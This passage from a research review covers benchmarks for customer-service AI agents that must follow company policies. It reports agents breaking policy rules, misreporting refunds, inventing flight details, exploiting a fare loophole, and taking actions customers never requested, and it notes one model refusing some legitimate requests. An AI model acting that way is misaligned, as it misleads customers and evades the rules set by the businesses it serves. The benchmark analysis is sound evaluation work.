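| GPT-5, retail | 79 | 58 | 27 |
| GPT-5, airline | 60 | 44 | 27 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, retail | 61 | 27 | 56 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, airline | 48 | 30 | 38 |
| Mistral Large 3, retail | 68 | 16 | 76 |
| Mistral Large 3, airline | 40 | 9 | 78 |

The extra checks also changed the ranking. In retail, Mistral scored higher than Kimi on the ordinary measure but lower once corrupt successes were excluded. With these checks, GPT-5's pass^4 in retail fell from 58% to 24%.

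Cao and colleagues read all 131 corrupt successes in the airline domain and agreed with the GPT-5 judge on about 94% to 95% of them. This suggests that most of the violations GPT-5 reported were real, but it cannot show how many GPT-5 missed. In a random sample of 150 judgements from across the study, they agreed with 89.3%.

These rates are much higher than those in *Near-Miss*, partly because the six checks cover statements as well as actions. In the airline domain, 35.1% of the errors in GPT-5's corrupt successes were actions that broke the policy, and 29.7% were false statements about the policy. These percentages are consistent with a total of 37 errors, including 13 forbidden actions. GPT-5 passed about 120 airline attempts, so at most 11% of its passes involved a forbidden action.

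Mistral's most common error was misreporting data, including wrong refund calculations and invented flight details. If a customer is told the wrong refund amount but receives the right one, the service is poor but the airline has not overpaid. The six checks treat misreporting and overpayment as equally disqualifying, which Cao and colleagues list as a limitation.

Audits like this need a list of rules to check. AgentPex, a tool described in *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn), uses AI to extract the rules from an agent's prompt and then checks trajectories against them.

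### Wrong answer keys

The maintainers of Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) now offer a reduced version of τ-bench's airline domain, with 26 of the original 50 tasks. The 24 they removed have known problems in their grading or description, according to HAL's *Benchmark* page for the original domain.

Some of the excluded keys contain simple errors, such as the wrong passenger details. Others contradict the policy, for example by including flight cancellations that it forbids. Some task descriptions are ambiguous, and some request changes that no agent could make because the dates have already passed.

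Agents can pass flawed tasks as well as fail them. Claude Opus 4.1's score of 54.0% on HAL corresponds to 27 of the 50 original tasks, so it must have passed at least one of the 24 flawed ones. When the answer key breaks the policy, an agent that obeys the policy fails, while one that breaks it in the same way passes.

*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025), by a team at Amazon, analysed where agents' trajectories went wrong on τ-bench and produced the corrected tasks that Rabinovich and colleagues used. In March 2026, Yao and colleagues' company, Sierra, released τ³-bench with many of these corrections and others from outside contributors, including Anthropic.

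The *tau2 bench* documentation reports more than 75 task fixes across the airline, retail and banking domains. Developers removed incorrect expected actions, clarified ambiguous instructions and fixed impossible requirements. They also specified what the simulated customer should do when its first choice is unavailable. No one appears to have published scores for the same model before and after the fixes, so their overall effect is unknown.

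Even when the answer key is correct, an agent can fail a task without breaking a rule. Rabinovich and colleagues estimate that explicit policy violations account for about a quarter of failures in the airline domain. This fits their results for GPT-5 chat, which failed 48.0% of attempts and violated the policy in 12.0%, but not those for Gemini 3 Pro, which failed 22.9% and violated the policy in 20.5%. If both figures are shares of all attempts, most of Gemini's failures involved a broken rule, compared with a minority of GPT-5 chat's.

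### Upgrading first and then changing the flight

Some failures are harder to classify because the policy does not settle what the agent should do. The best example is two sentences that Cao quotes from the airline policy: "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" and "All reservations, including basic economy, can change cabin without changing the flights."

Suppose a customer with a basic economy ticket wants a different flight. The agent cannot change the flight directly, but it could reason as follows:

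1. Any reservation can change cabin, so the agent may upgrade the ticket to economy and keep the same flights.
2. The reservation is now in economy, so the ban on changing basic economy flights no longer applies.
3. Economy reservations can change flights, so the agent may now make the change the customer wanted.

The phrase "without changing the flights" could mean that the customer may change cabin only if the flights stay the same, or just that a cabin change need not affect the flights. The workaround satisfies both readings because the flights stay the same during the upgrade.

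The policy gives no basis for deciding whether a ticket sold as basic economy keeps its restrictions after an upgrade. An airline might object that upgrading to avoid the restrictions defeats the purpose of a cheap, inflexible fare. But the customer pays the fare difference, so the airline may be content to sell the extra flexibility.

τ²-bench's answer keys supported both. In Task 32, Ivan Rossi wants to replace a connecting flight from Newark to Los Angeles with a nonstop one. Rossi has a basic economy ticket and is willing to upgrade if the agent explains the restriction. The key upgrades the reservation and then changes the flight. In Task 45, a customer with a family emergency asks for a refund, then a new date, then insurance. The key requires the agent to refuse everything, so an agent that offers an upgrade followed by a date change fails.

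Cao examined four attempts each by GPT-5, Kimi K2 Thinking and Mistral Large 3. On Task 32, only one of the 12 attempts passed. GPT-5 and Mistral described the upgrade as a way to allow the change, while Kimi argued that the restriction still applied. In one attempt, each model made the upgrade and the flight change in a single tool call. Cao considers the result equivalent to the answer key's, but all three attempts scored zero. On Task 45, GPT-5 and Kimi each tried the workaround once and failed because of it.

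τ³-bench changed the customers' instructions in both tasks. Rossi now asks for the upgrade and then the flight change, while the customer in Task 45 refuses to upgrade under any circumstances. Each task now has a clearer answer, but the policy has not changed. Cao proposes adding a sentence to the policy that forbids the agent to suggest an upgrade as a workaround unless the customer asks for it. That would produce the intended result in both tasks and in any future ones.

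*DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) cites a related case in which Claude Opus 4.5 used a policy loophole to resolve an airline booking task in τ²-bench, and describes the solution as technically valid but unintended. An agent that finds such a solution may understand the policy better than one that refuses at once, but it scores lower if the answer key accepts only the refusal.

### How much ambiguity affects the scores

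Cao calls a point in a policy a loophole if a competent agent could justify more than one action from the text. Cao first read the airline and retail policies clause by clause, with AI assistance, looking for missing cases, unclear boundaries, unstated assumptions and rules that combine in unclear ways. Cao found 15 loopholes in the airline policy and two in the retail policy, then examined the three models' trajectories to see which ones affected tasks. Five of the airline loopholes affected seven of the 50 airline tasks, and no loophole affected a retail task.

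The table gives success rates on the airline tasks in per cent.

| Model | Seven affected tasks | Other 43 tasks | All 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 32.1 | 64.5 | 60.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 42.9 | 48.3 | 47.5 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 35.7 | 40.7 | 40.0 |

Dropping the seven tasks would raise GPT-5's score by 4.5 points and the other models' scores by less than one point. GPT-5 failed 80 of its 200 attempts, and 19 of those failures were on the affected tasks, so up to about a quarter of its failures may not be real failures.

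Cao argues that ambiguity, not difficulty, explains the pattern, since harder tasks should hurt the strongest model least. The evidence is limited because Cao could only confirm that a loophole affected a task if at least one attempt had failed, which makes the affected tasks look harder than the rest. Most of GPT-5's large drop also comes from three tasks that it failed in all four attempts.

Two of those three tasks provide better evidence than the averages. In both, a customer complains about a delayed flight. The policy lets the agent offer a certificate to a customer who wants to change or cancel, "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". GPT-5 treated this as requiring the change or cancellation to come first. The original answer keys included a certificate even though the reservation was neither changed nor cancelled.

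In one attempt, GPT-5 changed the customer's flights to meet the condition and then issued a certificate for $150, the amount in the key. The attempt scored zero because the key did not include the flight change. In its other seven attempts at the two tasks, GPT-5 withheld the certificate.

τ³-bench later adopted GPT-5's reading. It removed the certificate from both keys and stated explicitly in the instructions that the customer does not want to change or cancel. If those seven attempts contained no other mistakes and would have gone the same way under the new instructions, they would now pass, and GPT-5's airline score would rise from 60.0% to 63.5%. This is a rough estimate, but it shows that a few disputed keys can move a 50-task score by several points.

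The retail policy also has gaps, but its tools stop agents from exploiting them. For example, the policy doesn't say clearly whether a customer can cancel an order after modifying it, but a modified order no longer has the status "pending", so the tool rejects the cancellation. The airline's tools leave such checks to the agent, so the agent's reading of the policy decides the outcome. Cao notes that the airline policy is also more complex, and comparing two domains can't separate the effect of that complexity from the effect of the tools.

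### A benchmark built on ambiguity

DRIP-R takes the opposite approach to τ-bench, using only cases with no single correct outcome. Borkakoty and colleagues, some of them at Amazon, based it on Amazon's real return policy, which accepts most products within 30 days if they are in "original or unused condition" but does not define the phrase. A customer who has tried on shoes indoors might reasonably expect a refund that an agent might reasonably refuse.

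GPT-4.1 identified ambiguities in the policy, and two experts checked them. The team built 40 return requests around these ambiguities and combined each with ten customer personalities, making 400 scenarios. The agent can grant a full or partial refund, offer a gift card or replacement, refuse, or hand the case to a human. The customer can also give up.

Borkakoty and colleagues compare the policies' readability using the Flesch–Kincaid grade, which estimates the years of US schooling a reader needs. The Amazon policy scores 11.89, compared with 9.55 for τ-bench, 9.50 for τ²-bench and 7.94 for ST-WebAgentBench, which tests agents that use websites. The grade depends only on sentence length and syllables per word, so the Amazon policy is harder to read but not necessarily more ambiguous. The τ²-bench airline policy has 15 loopholes despite its lower grade.

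As agents, GPT-5, GPT-4.1, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.6-35B all reached the same outcome in only 4.2% of scenarios, and each reached a different outcome in 13.3%.

Much of this disagreement comes from variation between attempts by the same model. In repeated runs on 98 scenarios, two attempts by the same model had the same outcome 69.5% of the time for GPT-4.1 and 34.2% for GPT-5. The two models agreed 21.1% of the time. The simulated customers also varied from run to run, so the agents don't account for all of the inconsistency.

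All four models also refused returns more often when told to be direct than when told to be very helpful. A company could therefore change how often its agent grants refunds just by adjusting the agent's tone.

To test whether ambiguity itself caused problems, the team ran 80 scenarios with text added to clarify the policy. The average policy-adherence score rose by 0.26 on a five-point scale. A separate version, which added fixed rules to the agent's prompt, averaged worse than the clarified policy on every measure. The improvement suggests clearer policies help, although a higher adherence score does not show that the models agreed on more outcomes.

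### Objectivity and realism

A defender of τ-bench can reply that its scoring is objective because each task has one agreed outcome. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) calls the database comparison rigorous and deterministic, and Yao and colleagues call it efficient and faithful. Two laboratories that score the same trajectory will get the same result. Pass^k also depends on this consistency, because a judge that scored the same behavior differently across attempts would make the agent look unreliable.

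DRIP-R shows that judges can disagree widely about policy adherence when there is no agreed outcome. Borkakoty and colleagues had three language models judge the same 320 conversations. Two gave average adherence scores of about 2.6 out of 5, while the third gave 4.63. Pairs of expert annotators chose exactly the same score only 23% of the time, though they were within one point of each other 72% of the time. Scores like these can help rank models, but they cannot establish whether an agent followed the policy in a particular case.

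However, deterministic scoring only guarantees the same verdict every time. If an answer key includes a cancellation that the policy forbids, every laboratory will get the same wrong result. The do-nothing agent also passes 19 airline tasks without taking any action, which contradicts another claim in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, that comparing final database states captures whether the agent executed the correct sequence of actions.

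Benchmark developers can fix some of these problems while keeping the scoring objective. For example, Rabinovich and colleagues' program checks the log to see whether the agent looked up a booking before cancelling it. An answer key can also list several acceptable final database states, and Cao recommends accepting more than one outcome when the policy is truly unclear. But someone has to think of every defensible outcome in advance.

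Removing the ambiguity is easier, but it makes the test less realistic. In Task 45 of τ³-bench, the customer has a family emergency and needs a new flight, but refuses the upgrade that might make one possible. Few real travellers would do that. The instruction to refuse leaves a single correct answer because the agent no longer has to make the difficult decision.

Clarifying the policy, as Cao suggests, lets the customer behave more naturally, but it gives the agent a clearer document than many companies have. Human employees can handle unclear rules by asking a supervisor or following precedent, and an agent may need to recognise when to hand over a case. On a benchmark with a single correct outcome, an agent can earn credit for recognising this only when the answer key requires the handover. In DRIP-R, where handing over is one of several defensible choices, the agents handed over 16% of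 cases.

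## τ²-bench and τ³-bench: composed tasks and a large knowledge base

Yao and colleagues wrote τ-bench's tasks by hand, but some of the answer keys contradicted the policy. For its successor, *τ²-Bench*, another team at Sierra (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) wrote a program that assembles tasks and checks each solution. They kept the airline and retail domains and used the program for a new one, telecom.

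### A customer who can use tools

The telecom agent provides technical support for a mobile phone company. It has 13 tools for working with the company's records, for example to look up a customer or enable roaming. The simulated customer has another 30 tools, mostly for checking and changing the settings of a simulated phone. The agent can't see the phone, so it has to ask the customer what the screen shows and then give instructions.

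In one task, John Smith's phone shows "No Service". The agent finds Smith's record and asks whether airplane mode is on. The simulator calls a tool that returns the phone's status and tells the agent that airplane mode is on. Turning it off doesn't restore the signal, so the agent asks about the SIM card. The phone doesn't recognise the card, so Smith takes the card out and puts it back in, which restores the signal.

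The tools also make the simulated customer more reliable, because the state of the phone determines many of the customer's answers. Annotators found simulator errors serious enough to prevent success in 3 of 50 telecom conversations (6%), compared with 13 of 100 in the airline domain.

### How the generator builds a task

Each task starts with a working phone and account, and the generator breaks them in one or more ways. Barres and colleagues define each fault by three kinds of function:

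- Initialisation functions create the fault, for example by turning airplane mode on.
- Solution functions are the tool calls that repair it, such as turning airplane mode off.
- Assertion functions check the result, for example that the phone has service.

The team sorted the faults into 15 groups, putting faults that exclude each other in the same group. The generator picks at most one fault from each group. If group *i* contains *n*ᵢ faults, the number of possible combinations, before any further restrictions, is:

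(*n*₁ + 1) × (*n*₂ + 1) × … − 1

The 1 added to each group's size counts the option of picking nothing from it, and the 1 subtracted at the end removes the case with no faults. For example, one group of two faults and two groups of one fault each would give 3 × 2 × 2 − 1 = 11 tasks. The real groups yielded 2,285 tasks, and the team kept 114 with a balanced mix of problems and numbers of faults.

The program then applies each task's solution and confirms that all the assertions hold and that the problem persists until the last repair. An agent that does nothing would therefore fail every repair task, although it passes some of τ-bench's tasks. Some faults have no solution, such as a SIM card locked by a wrong PIN. *Banking Data And Task Explorer*, a guide to the benchmark's code, counts 32 generated tasks with such faults, where the agent has to transfer the customer to a human.

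These checks guarantee that a solution exists, but not that a successful agent followed the policy. For example, the policy requires the agent to confirm the price before adding data to a customer's plan. An agent that skips this step can still pass, because the assertions check only whether the phone works.

After creating the tasks, Barres and colleagues had language models draft a policy from the tasks and their solutions, then refined the draft by hand. The policy therefore probably fits its tasks more closely than a company's rules fit its customers' problems.

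### Longer repairs and lower scores

At launch, GPT-4.1 completed 34% of telecom tasks on a single attempt, compared with 56% in airline and 74% in retail. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 49% of telecom tasks. GPT-5 has since reached 94%, according to Inspect Evals' *Tau2*, a reimplementation from the UK AI Security Institute.

In the launch results, success fell as the number of required actions rose. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini scored close to zero on tasks that needed more than seven actions. Their scores also tended to fall as the number of faults rose.

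The longest tasks differ from the others in more than length, however. The 114 tasks cover three kinds of problem:

| Problem | Tasks | Faults per task | Average actions | Most actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No service | 29 | 2–5 | 2.3 | 8 |
| Mobile data | 36 | 2–7 | 4.3 | 8 |
| Picture messages | 49 | 2–9 | 6.0 | 12 |

Every task that needs more than eight actions is about picture messages, so the results for the longest tasks could partly reflect something difficult about that problem. These results also come from few tasks, since only ten have eight or nine faults.

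The customer's personality also affects the score. τ²-bench randomly gave each customer no description, an "easy" one (an office administrator who is comfortable with phones) or a "hard" one (a retired librarian who is easily flustered). Agents tended to do better with easy customers than with hard ones. Customers with no description were about as difficult as the hard ones, or more difficult.

### Reasoning, coordination and a rewritten policy

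An agent can fail a telecom task because it can't work out the repair or because it can't guide the customer through it. Barres and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 and o4-mini in two other modes to separate these causes.

In No-User mode, the agent controls the phone directly and receives a ticket that describes the problem. GPT-4.1 scored 18 percentage points lower, and o4-mini 25 points lower, when they had to work through a simulated customer instead. Some of the drop may have other causes, because the ticket also specifies what counts as a solution, and the simulated customer can end the conversation too early.

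The difference between the modes was 30 to 40 points on short tasks but less than 20 on long ones. Long repairs were therefore hard for the agents even without a customer.

In Oracle Plan mode, the agent receives the full list of correct tool calls and only has to carry them out with the customer. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini both did better in this mode than in the ordinary one, and o4-mini gained more.

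The team also rewrote the policy as a workflow, with more specific steps for each kind of problem. This slightly improved scores in the ordinary and No-User modes but lowered them in Oracle Plan mode, perhaps because a second set of instructions confused agents that already had the answer.

This experiment changes the policy while keeping the tasks and tools the same, which τ-bench did only by deleting the policy. It varies how explicitly the policy describes the procedure, but not how many conditions the agent has to resolve. The experiment suggests that a company might get slightly better results by spelling out its procedures, but it doesn't show how much worse an agent would do under more deeply nested rules.

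### What "controlled complexity" controls

Barres and colleagues say that their generator ensures "controlled complexity". It controls task complexity, which is how much a particular case demands, including the number of faults and the actions needed to fix them. Policy complexity is a property of the policy document, including its length, number of rules and workflow depth.

A task's length and the complexity of its rules can vary independently. Correcting the same spelling mistake on nine bookings is a long task with a simple rule. Adding one extra suitcase is a short task, but the fee may depend on membership tier, cabin and destination.

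All the telecom tasks share one policy, but fixing a phone with nine faults requires more of the policy's rules than fixing a phone with two. Picture messages need mobile data, which needs service, so the agent may have to work through all three parts of the troubleshooting guide. The rule for each fault is the same in long and short tasks. For example, if airplane mode is on, the customer should turn it off, whatever else is wrong with the phone.

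Each extra fault gives an agent another chance to fail, so scores could drop as tasks get longer even if every repair were equally easy. The published curve shows that agents do worse on longer tasks, but not how they would cope with more complicated rules.

The control is still useful because every telecom task uses the same document and tools, so neither can explain why agents fail more often on long repairs. ComplexBench's deeper instructions and AgentIF's longer prompts also differ from the rest in their text, so it's unclear which difference lowered the scores. The telecom result also matters to companies with simple rules, because an agent that reliably fixes one fault may not be able to fix five in the same task.

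The full set of tasks would allow a stricter test. According to *Banking Data And Task Explorer*, the generator tries every combination of faults and discards those that don't fit the customer's problem, so many tasks should have a counterpart with exactly one fault fewer. Comparing these pairs would show how much harder each extra fault makes a task, without confusing that effect with the difference between picture-message and lost-service problems. Testing the effect of policy complexity would instead require keeping the same broken phone and changing the rules.

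### A bank with 698 documents

Besides correcting the older tasks, τ³-bench extends the benchmark in two ways. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in spoken conversations with varied accents and realistic background audio. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) greatly enlarges the policy by adding a banking domain in which the agent has to search for the rules.

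The knowledge base of the fictional Rho-Bank has 698 documents totaling about 195,000 tokens, nearly four times Liu and colleagues' estimate for policy prompts in industry. Many documents give product details, such as an account's fees and interest rates, while others set out procedures for staff. On average, each of the 97 tasks requires 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls. At the average document length, the documents required for one task total about 5,200 tokens, five times the length of a whole τ-bench policy.

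The agent starts with 14 tools. Another 51 appear only in the documents, under names such as "close_bank_account_7392", and the agent must find and unlock each one before using it. The number at the end makes the name hard to guess.

Shi and colleagues had language models generate a structured table of products and their terms, then turn it into articles. People wrote the tasks with help from a model and adjusted the documents to match. They also listed the minimum set of documents each task required. Two reviewers who had not helped write the tasks checked these lists and the expected final database.

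The team compared several ways of searching:

- Embedding search represents texts as lists of numbers and returns the ten documents whose meaning seems closest to the agent's query.
- BM25, a keyword method, returns the ten documents that best match the words in the query.
- A terminal lets the agent search and open the documents as files, using ordinary Unix commands.

They also ran agents with the needed documents in the prompt, with the entire knowledge base in the prompt, and with no documents. The table gives single-attempt success rates in per cent, with all models set to high reasoning effort.

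| Model | Needed documents supplied | Terminal search | All documents in prompt | No documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.7 | 24.7 | – | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.3 | 20.6 | 8.8 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33.2 | 15.7 | 11.1 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 32.7 | 25.5 | 11.9 | 1.0 |

The knowledge base was too long for Opus 4.5's context window. Among agents that had to search it, GPT-5.2 scored highest at launch, with 25.5%. The top score had risen to 51.3% by December 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*. At launch, no agent that had to search achieved a pass^4 above 13.4%, while Opus 4.5 achieved a pass^4 of 26.8% when given the documents it needed.

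Similar scores can hide very different service. With the terminal, GPT-5.2 took about 26 minutes per task and Opus 4.5 about three.

Agents almost always failed the banking tasks without the documents, whereas GPT-4o kept most of its τ-bench retail score without the policy. The banking tasks clearly depend on the knowledge base, but not necessarily on its rules. An agent without the documents also lacks the names of most of its tools, so it would usually fail even if it guessed the bank's policy perfectly.

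### The effect of a longer document

The best evidence on prompt length is a comparison between agents given only the documents they needed and agents given all 698. The tasks were the same, and both groups had the necessary information in the prompt. With all 698 documents, GPT-5.2's score fell from 32.7% to 11.9%, and Gemini 3 Flash's fell from 36.3% to 8.8%.

This is close to the controlled test that AgentIF lacks, which would lengthen a prompt with irrelevant text and keep the task the same. But the added documents are more distracting than neutral filler. Someone looking for the terms of one savings account now has to distinguish it from many similar accounts, so the comparison measures the combined effect of length and confusing content. It also covers only two sizes, so it can't show whether the difficulty begins at 20,000 tokens or 150,000.

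GPT-5.2 did better when it searched than when it had everything in the prompt. A company with a policy of this size might get better results by letting the agent look up rules as needed. Retrieval failed in Liu and colleagues' small trial, but the agents in τ-Knowledge could search again after learning something new.

### Why agents failed

Every model failed more than 60% of attempts even when given the documents it needed. Opus 4.5 failed only about a fifth less often with the documents supplied than with terminal search, and GPT-5.2 only about a tenth less often. With terminal search, GPT-5.2 scored slightly higher than Opus 4.5, even though it found only 46% of the needed material and Opus 4.5 found 62%.

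Shi and colleagues used language models to explain the failed attempts and group the explanations. They highlight four patterns:

| Pattern | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor searches and unjustified assumptions | About 23% | A customer asks for the account with the best referral bonus, and the agent considers only credit cards |
| Misjudged links between products | About 14.5% | The agent recommends a savings account with a promotional bonus, although another pays more without it |
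| Wrong order of actions | About 5% | The agent requests a higher credit limit while a dispute is pending, so the bank rejects it |
| Trusting the customer's claims | About 4% | A customer says the bank has approved every dispute, and the agent pays the credits without checking |

These patterns cover less than half of the failures. In a later analysis, Sierra's *τ-knowledge* describes another common mistake, in which agents complete the correct actions and then take another that the customer never requested. An agent might replace a lost card and also file a fraud dispute.

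In the ordering problems, simple rules can combine into a difficult case. A customer, Jordan Chen, asks the agent to close a savings account, open a business account, close a checking account and open a new savings account, in that order. The bank won't open a business account for anyone with a closed account. It also requires customers to have an account at least 14 days old before opening a savings account, and closing Chen's two old accounts would leave only a 12-day-old one. The agent therefore has to open both new accounts before closing anything. Each rule contains a single condition, so counting workflow depth would not capture the difficulty.

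### Several skills in one score

Other banking rules are deeply nested. Yuki Nakamura wants to close a credit card because of its annual fee. Under the bank's retention procedure, the agent first checks pending disputes and replacement cards, the account's age, and any unpaid balance. Nakamura owes $75 and agrees to pay it. If the bank has no record of another closure request in the past year, the agent asks for the reason and logs it. If the reason is the annual fee and the customer has been with the bank for at least two years, the agent then offers to waive the fee for a year. Nakamura has been a customer for three years, so the correct outcome is that the fee is waived and the account stays open.

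An agent that closes the card instead may never have found the procedure, or may have found it and missed the two-year condition. It could also have miscalculated how long Nakamura had been a customer, or failed to find the tool that applies the waiver. The attempt scores zero in all of these cases.

When the agent is given the documents it needs, a failed search can't explain its errors. It could still misread the several thousand tokens of text, misapply the rules, mishandle the conversation with the customer or make the wrong tool calls. In this setting, GPT-5.2 scored 32.7% at high reasoning effort and 15.7% with reasoning turned off. Reasoning could be helping with nested conditions, but it could equally be helping with arithmetic or planning.

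The scoring may catch some skipped checks that τ-bench misses. The agent's instructions warn that unlocking a tool without using it "causes issues in database logging", which suggests that the database records each unlocked tool. If so, an agent that never unlocks the tool for checking Nakamura's past requests would leave the database in the wrong final state. An agent that unlocks an unnecessary tool as a precaution could fail for the same reason.

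A researcher could measure the effect of the rules themselves by supplying the needed documents and running Nakamura's case under several versions of the procedure, starting with one that offers every customer the waiver. Shi and colleagues' method could make this easier, because it lets them change a product's terms in the underlying table and regenerate the affected articles. So far, they have used it to build only one bank, with one set of rules.

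## Benchmarks that grade or generate policies

Several recent benchmarks generate their test items automatically or sort policies by difficulty. Each team needed to determine the right answers without having a person work through every case. Some start from rules written as code, while others use a language model to turn ordinary prose into tests.

### Procedures written as both text and code

*AgentOrca* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the agent every rule in English and enforces the same rule in code. The benchmark covers a bank, a motor vehicle department, a library, a healthcare service and an online market.

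Most rules state what the agent must verify before it acts. For example, before scheduling a driving test, it must confirm that the customer is old enough, is eligible for the test and has asked for a valid time slot. To create a test case, the program decides which of these conditions hold, and GPT-4o writes a matching customer request and database. The agent should schedule the driving test if all three conditions hold and refuse otherwise. Three conditions give eight possible combinations, so one rule can produce several test cases with the same policy and tools. Each test case cost about 1.4 cents to generate.

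An agent passes only if it takes no forbidden action, leaves the database in the state the program would have produced, and looks up the required facts before acting. τ-bench would pass an agent that skips a lookup and guesses correctly, but the lookup check can catch it.

GPT-4o passed 69.1% of the 663 tasks, and the other six models tested in every domain passed between 31% and 49%. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, passed 91.5% in healthcare, the only domain where the team tested it. Models failed much more often when a simulated customer kept pressing for forbidden actions. In healthcare, this cut Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pass rate from 51.2% to 25.6%.

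Pass rates fell as the number of constraints on an action rose, for every model except GPT-4o. But the actions also differed in other ways, and a bank transfer may be harder than a library loan for reasons other than the number of checks. In a better-controlled experiment, the team kept the tasks the same but removed the tools and rules that each task did not need. Every model except GPT-4o did much better with the shorter prompt, so part of the difficulty lay in finding the relevant rules.

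In June 2025 the team released a larger version, renamed *SOPBench*, with seven domains, 167 tools and more than 900 tests. Many strong models still passed only 30% to 50% of the tests. *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for customer service in regulated industries, notes SOPBench's finding that agents can reach correct outcomes by incorrect procedures. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Compile, Then Page*, use SOPBench to test agents that work from executable pseudo-code while a program tracks the current step. *SOP-Bench* (2025), despite its nearly identical name, is a separate benchmark based on procedures that industry experts wrote.

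Writing the rules as code guarantees a definite answer, but it limits the benchmark to rules that code can express. Amazon's requirement that returned goods be in "original or unused condition" would have to be made more precise or left out. People also have to design the tools, databases and rules for each new domain.

### Single tool calls that break a rule

*AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues at Amazon Web Services, 2026) also gives each rule an executable check, but it generates the rules from templates. For example, the template "Each [operation] must not exceed [limit]" can become "Each transfer must not exceed $500" in an environment that has a tool for transfers. The templates fall into ten families, including spending limits, time windows and restrictions on other people's records.

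To build a test, one language model writes a request meant to lead to either a permitted or a forbidden action. A second model, which has not seen the policy, responds with a tool call. The environment runs the call, and a program labels it by checking it against the rule. The label therefore describes what the second model did, even if the request was meant to produce a different action. The team kept a test only if the program gave a definite result and a human reviewer approved the label. In a blind review of 100 test episodes, the reviewer agreed with 98% of the labels.

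The resulting dataset, PolicyGym, has 1,374 test episodes, half of which contain a violation. Every violation involves a tool that the agent is allowed to use, such as a transfer tool called with too large an amount. An agent therefore can't pass just by avoiding forbidden tools.

With the policy in its prompt, Claude Sonnet 5 still made a forbidden call in 13% to 15% of the episodes designed to produce one, and it refused about 9% of legitimate requests. Without the policy, it made a forbidden call in more than 98% of those episodes. Removing the policy had a far larger effect here than in Yao and colleagues' test on τ-bench, mostly because Shang and colleagues built these episodes from calls that the same model had already made without the policy. It was therefore bound to break the rules again in nearly all of them.

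The PolicyGym paper also trains a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, to check each proposed call before it runs. With this guard, about 8% of the attacks succeeded. The training data and the tests use the same templates, so the guard might do worse on a new kind of rule. PolicyGym does not grade its rules by complexity. Each violation can be identified from a single call, so the benchmark does not test whether an agent can follow a long procedure with several branches.

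### Random walks through a policy

Most companies have their policies only as prose. *IntellAgent* (Levi and Kadar, 2025) uses GPT-4o to list the rules in such a document and rate the difficulty of each. A smaller version of the model then rates from 1 to 10 how likely each pair of rules is to come up in the same conversation. The rules and these scores form a graph, with the rules as points and the scores as the strengths of the links between them.

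The program chooses a total difficulty and a starting rule at random, then moves from rule to rule. If *E*(*g*, *h*) is the score for rules *g* and *h*, the chance of moving from *g* to *h* is:

P(*h* | *g*) = *E*(*g*, *h*) ÷ (sum of *g*'s scores with all other rules)

The walk is more likely to go from a rule about cancellations to one about refunds than to one about choosing a cabin. It stops when the difficulties of the collected rules add up to the chosen total. GPT-4o then turns these rules into a customer's story and fills in the database.

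In one generated case, Emma Jones wants to change her address, and partway through she asks about her husband's recent order. The case combines two rules: the agent must confirm a customer's identity before changing an address, and it must refuse requests about another customer.

Levi and Kadar generated 1,000 cases for each of τ-bench's two domains, with total difficulty ranging from 2 to 11. The policy and tools stayed the same. Models did worse as difficulty rose, though at different rates. In the airline domain, Gemini 1.5 Pro was well ahead of GPT-4o mini up to level 10, but its lead disappeared above that. All the models had trouble with rules about customer consent, which τ-bench does not check.

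A level-10 case could combine two hard rules or five easy ones, so a higher level does not necessarily mean more deeply nested rules. Emma Jones's case is at level 5, but each of its rules needs just one check. The difficulty ratings are also only a language model's estimates.

Levi and Kadar support their method by comparing six models' scores on IntellAgent and τ-bench. The linear correlation was 0.98 in airline and 0.92 in retail. This is good evidence that the two tests rank models similarly, but not that the individual cases are correct, since six models of very different ability would probably come out in a similar order on many tests. The gaps between models can also differ widely despite the high correlation. In retail, Claude 3.5 Sonnet led GPT-4o by 18 points on τ-bench but by only three on IntellAgent. GPT-4o also wrote IntellAgent's cases, played the customers and judged the conversations,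 which may have raised its score.

### Checking the generated cases

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen, 2026), from IBM Research, examined the quality of the cases. The team ran IntellAgent with five models as case writers, from GPT-5.4 down to the tiny Llama 3.2 1B, and collected 975 cases. Three language models judged them, including GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which had also written some of the cases.

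The judges, which also included Gemini 2 Flash, rated from 1 to 10 how well each case's expected behaviour fitted the customer's story and the policy.

Cases written by stronger models generally scored higher. The low-scoring airline cases had five recurring faults: invented steps, missing requests for information, missing confirmations, wrong compensation and forbidden actions. In one case, a customer wants to cancel a reservation, but the expected behaviour has the agent start by modifying it and asking for a payment method. IntellAgent gives the expected behaviour to the simulated customer, who can end the conversation if the agent departs from it. An agent that correctly started with the cancellation could therefore fail, unless the judge caught the mistake in the expected behaviour.

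The ratings are uncertain. One person rated 50 of the cases, and the rank correlation between that person's ratings and the judges' scores ranged from 0.32 to 0.67. That is enough to tell a good set of cases from a poor one, but not to decide whether a particular case is sound.

Koren and colleagues also examined the 50 handwritten airline tasks in τ³-bench. The judges found an average of 0.38 to 0.60 attempted rule violations per task, compared with 1.5 to 2.3 in the best generated sets. Only 31% to 46% of the policy's rules would be broken by the customer's request in at least three tasks. A rule is less likely to reach three tasks in a set of 50 than in the generated sets of 100, but the result still suggests that many of the airline's rules get little testing.

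### What a logic solver can prove

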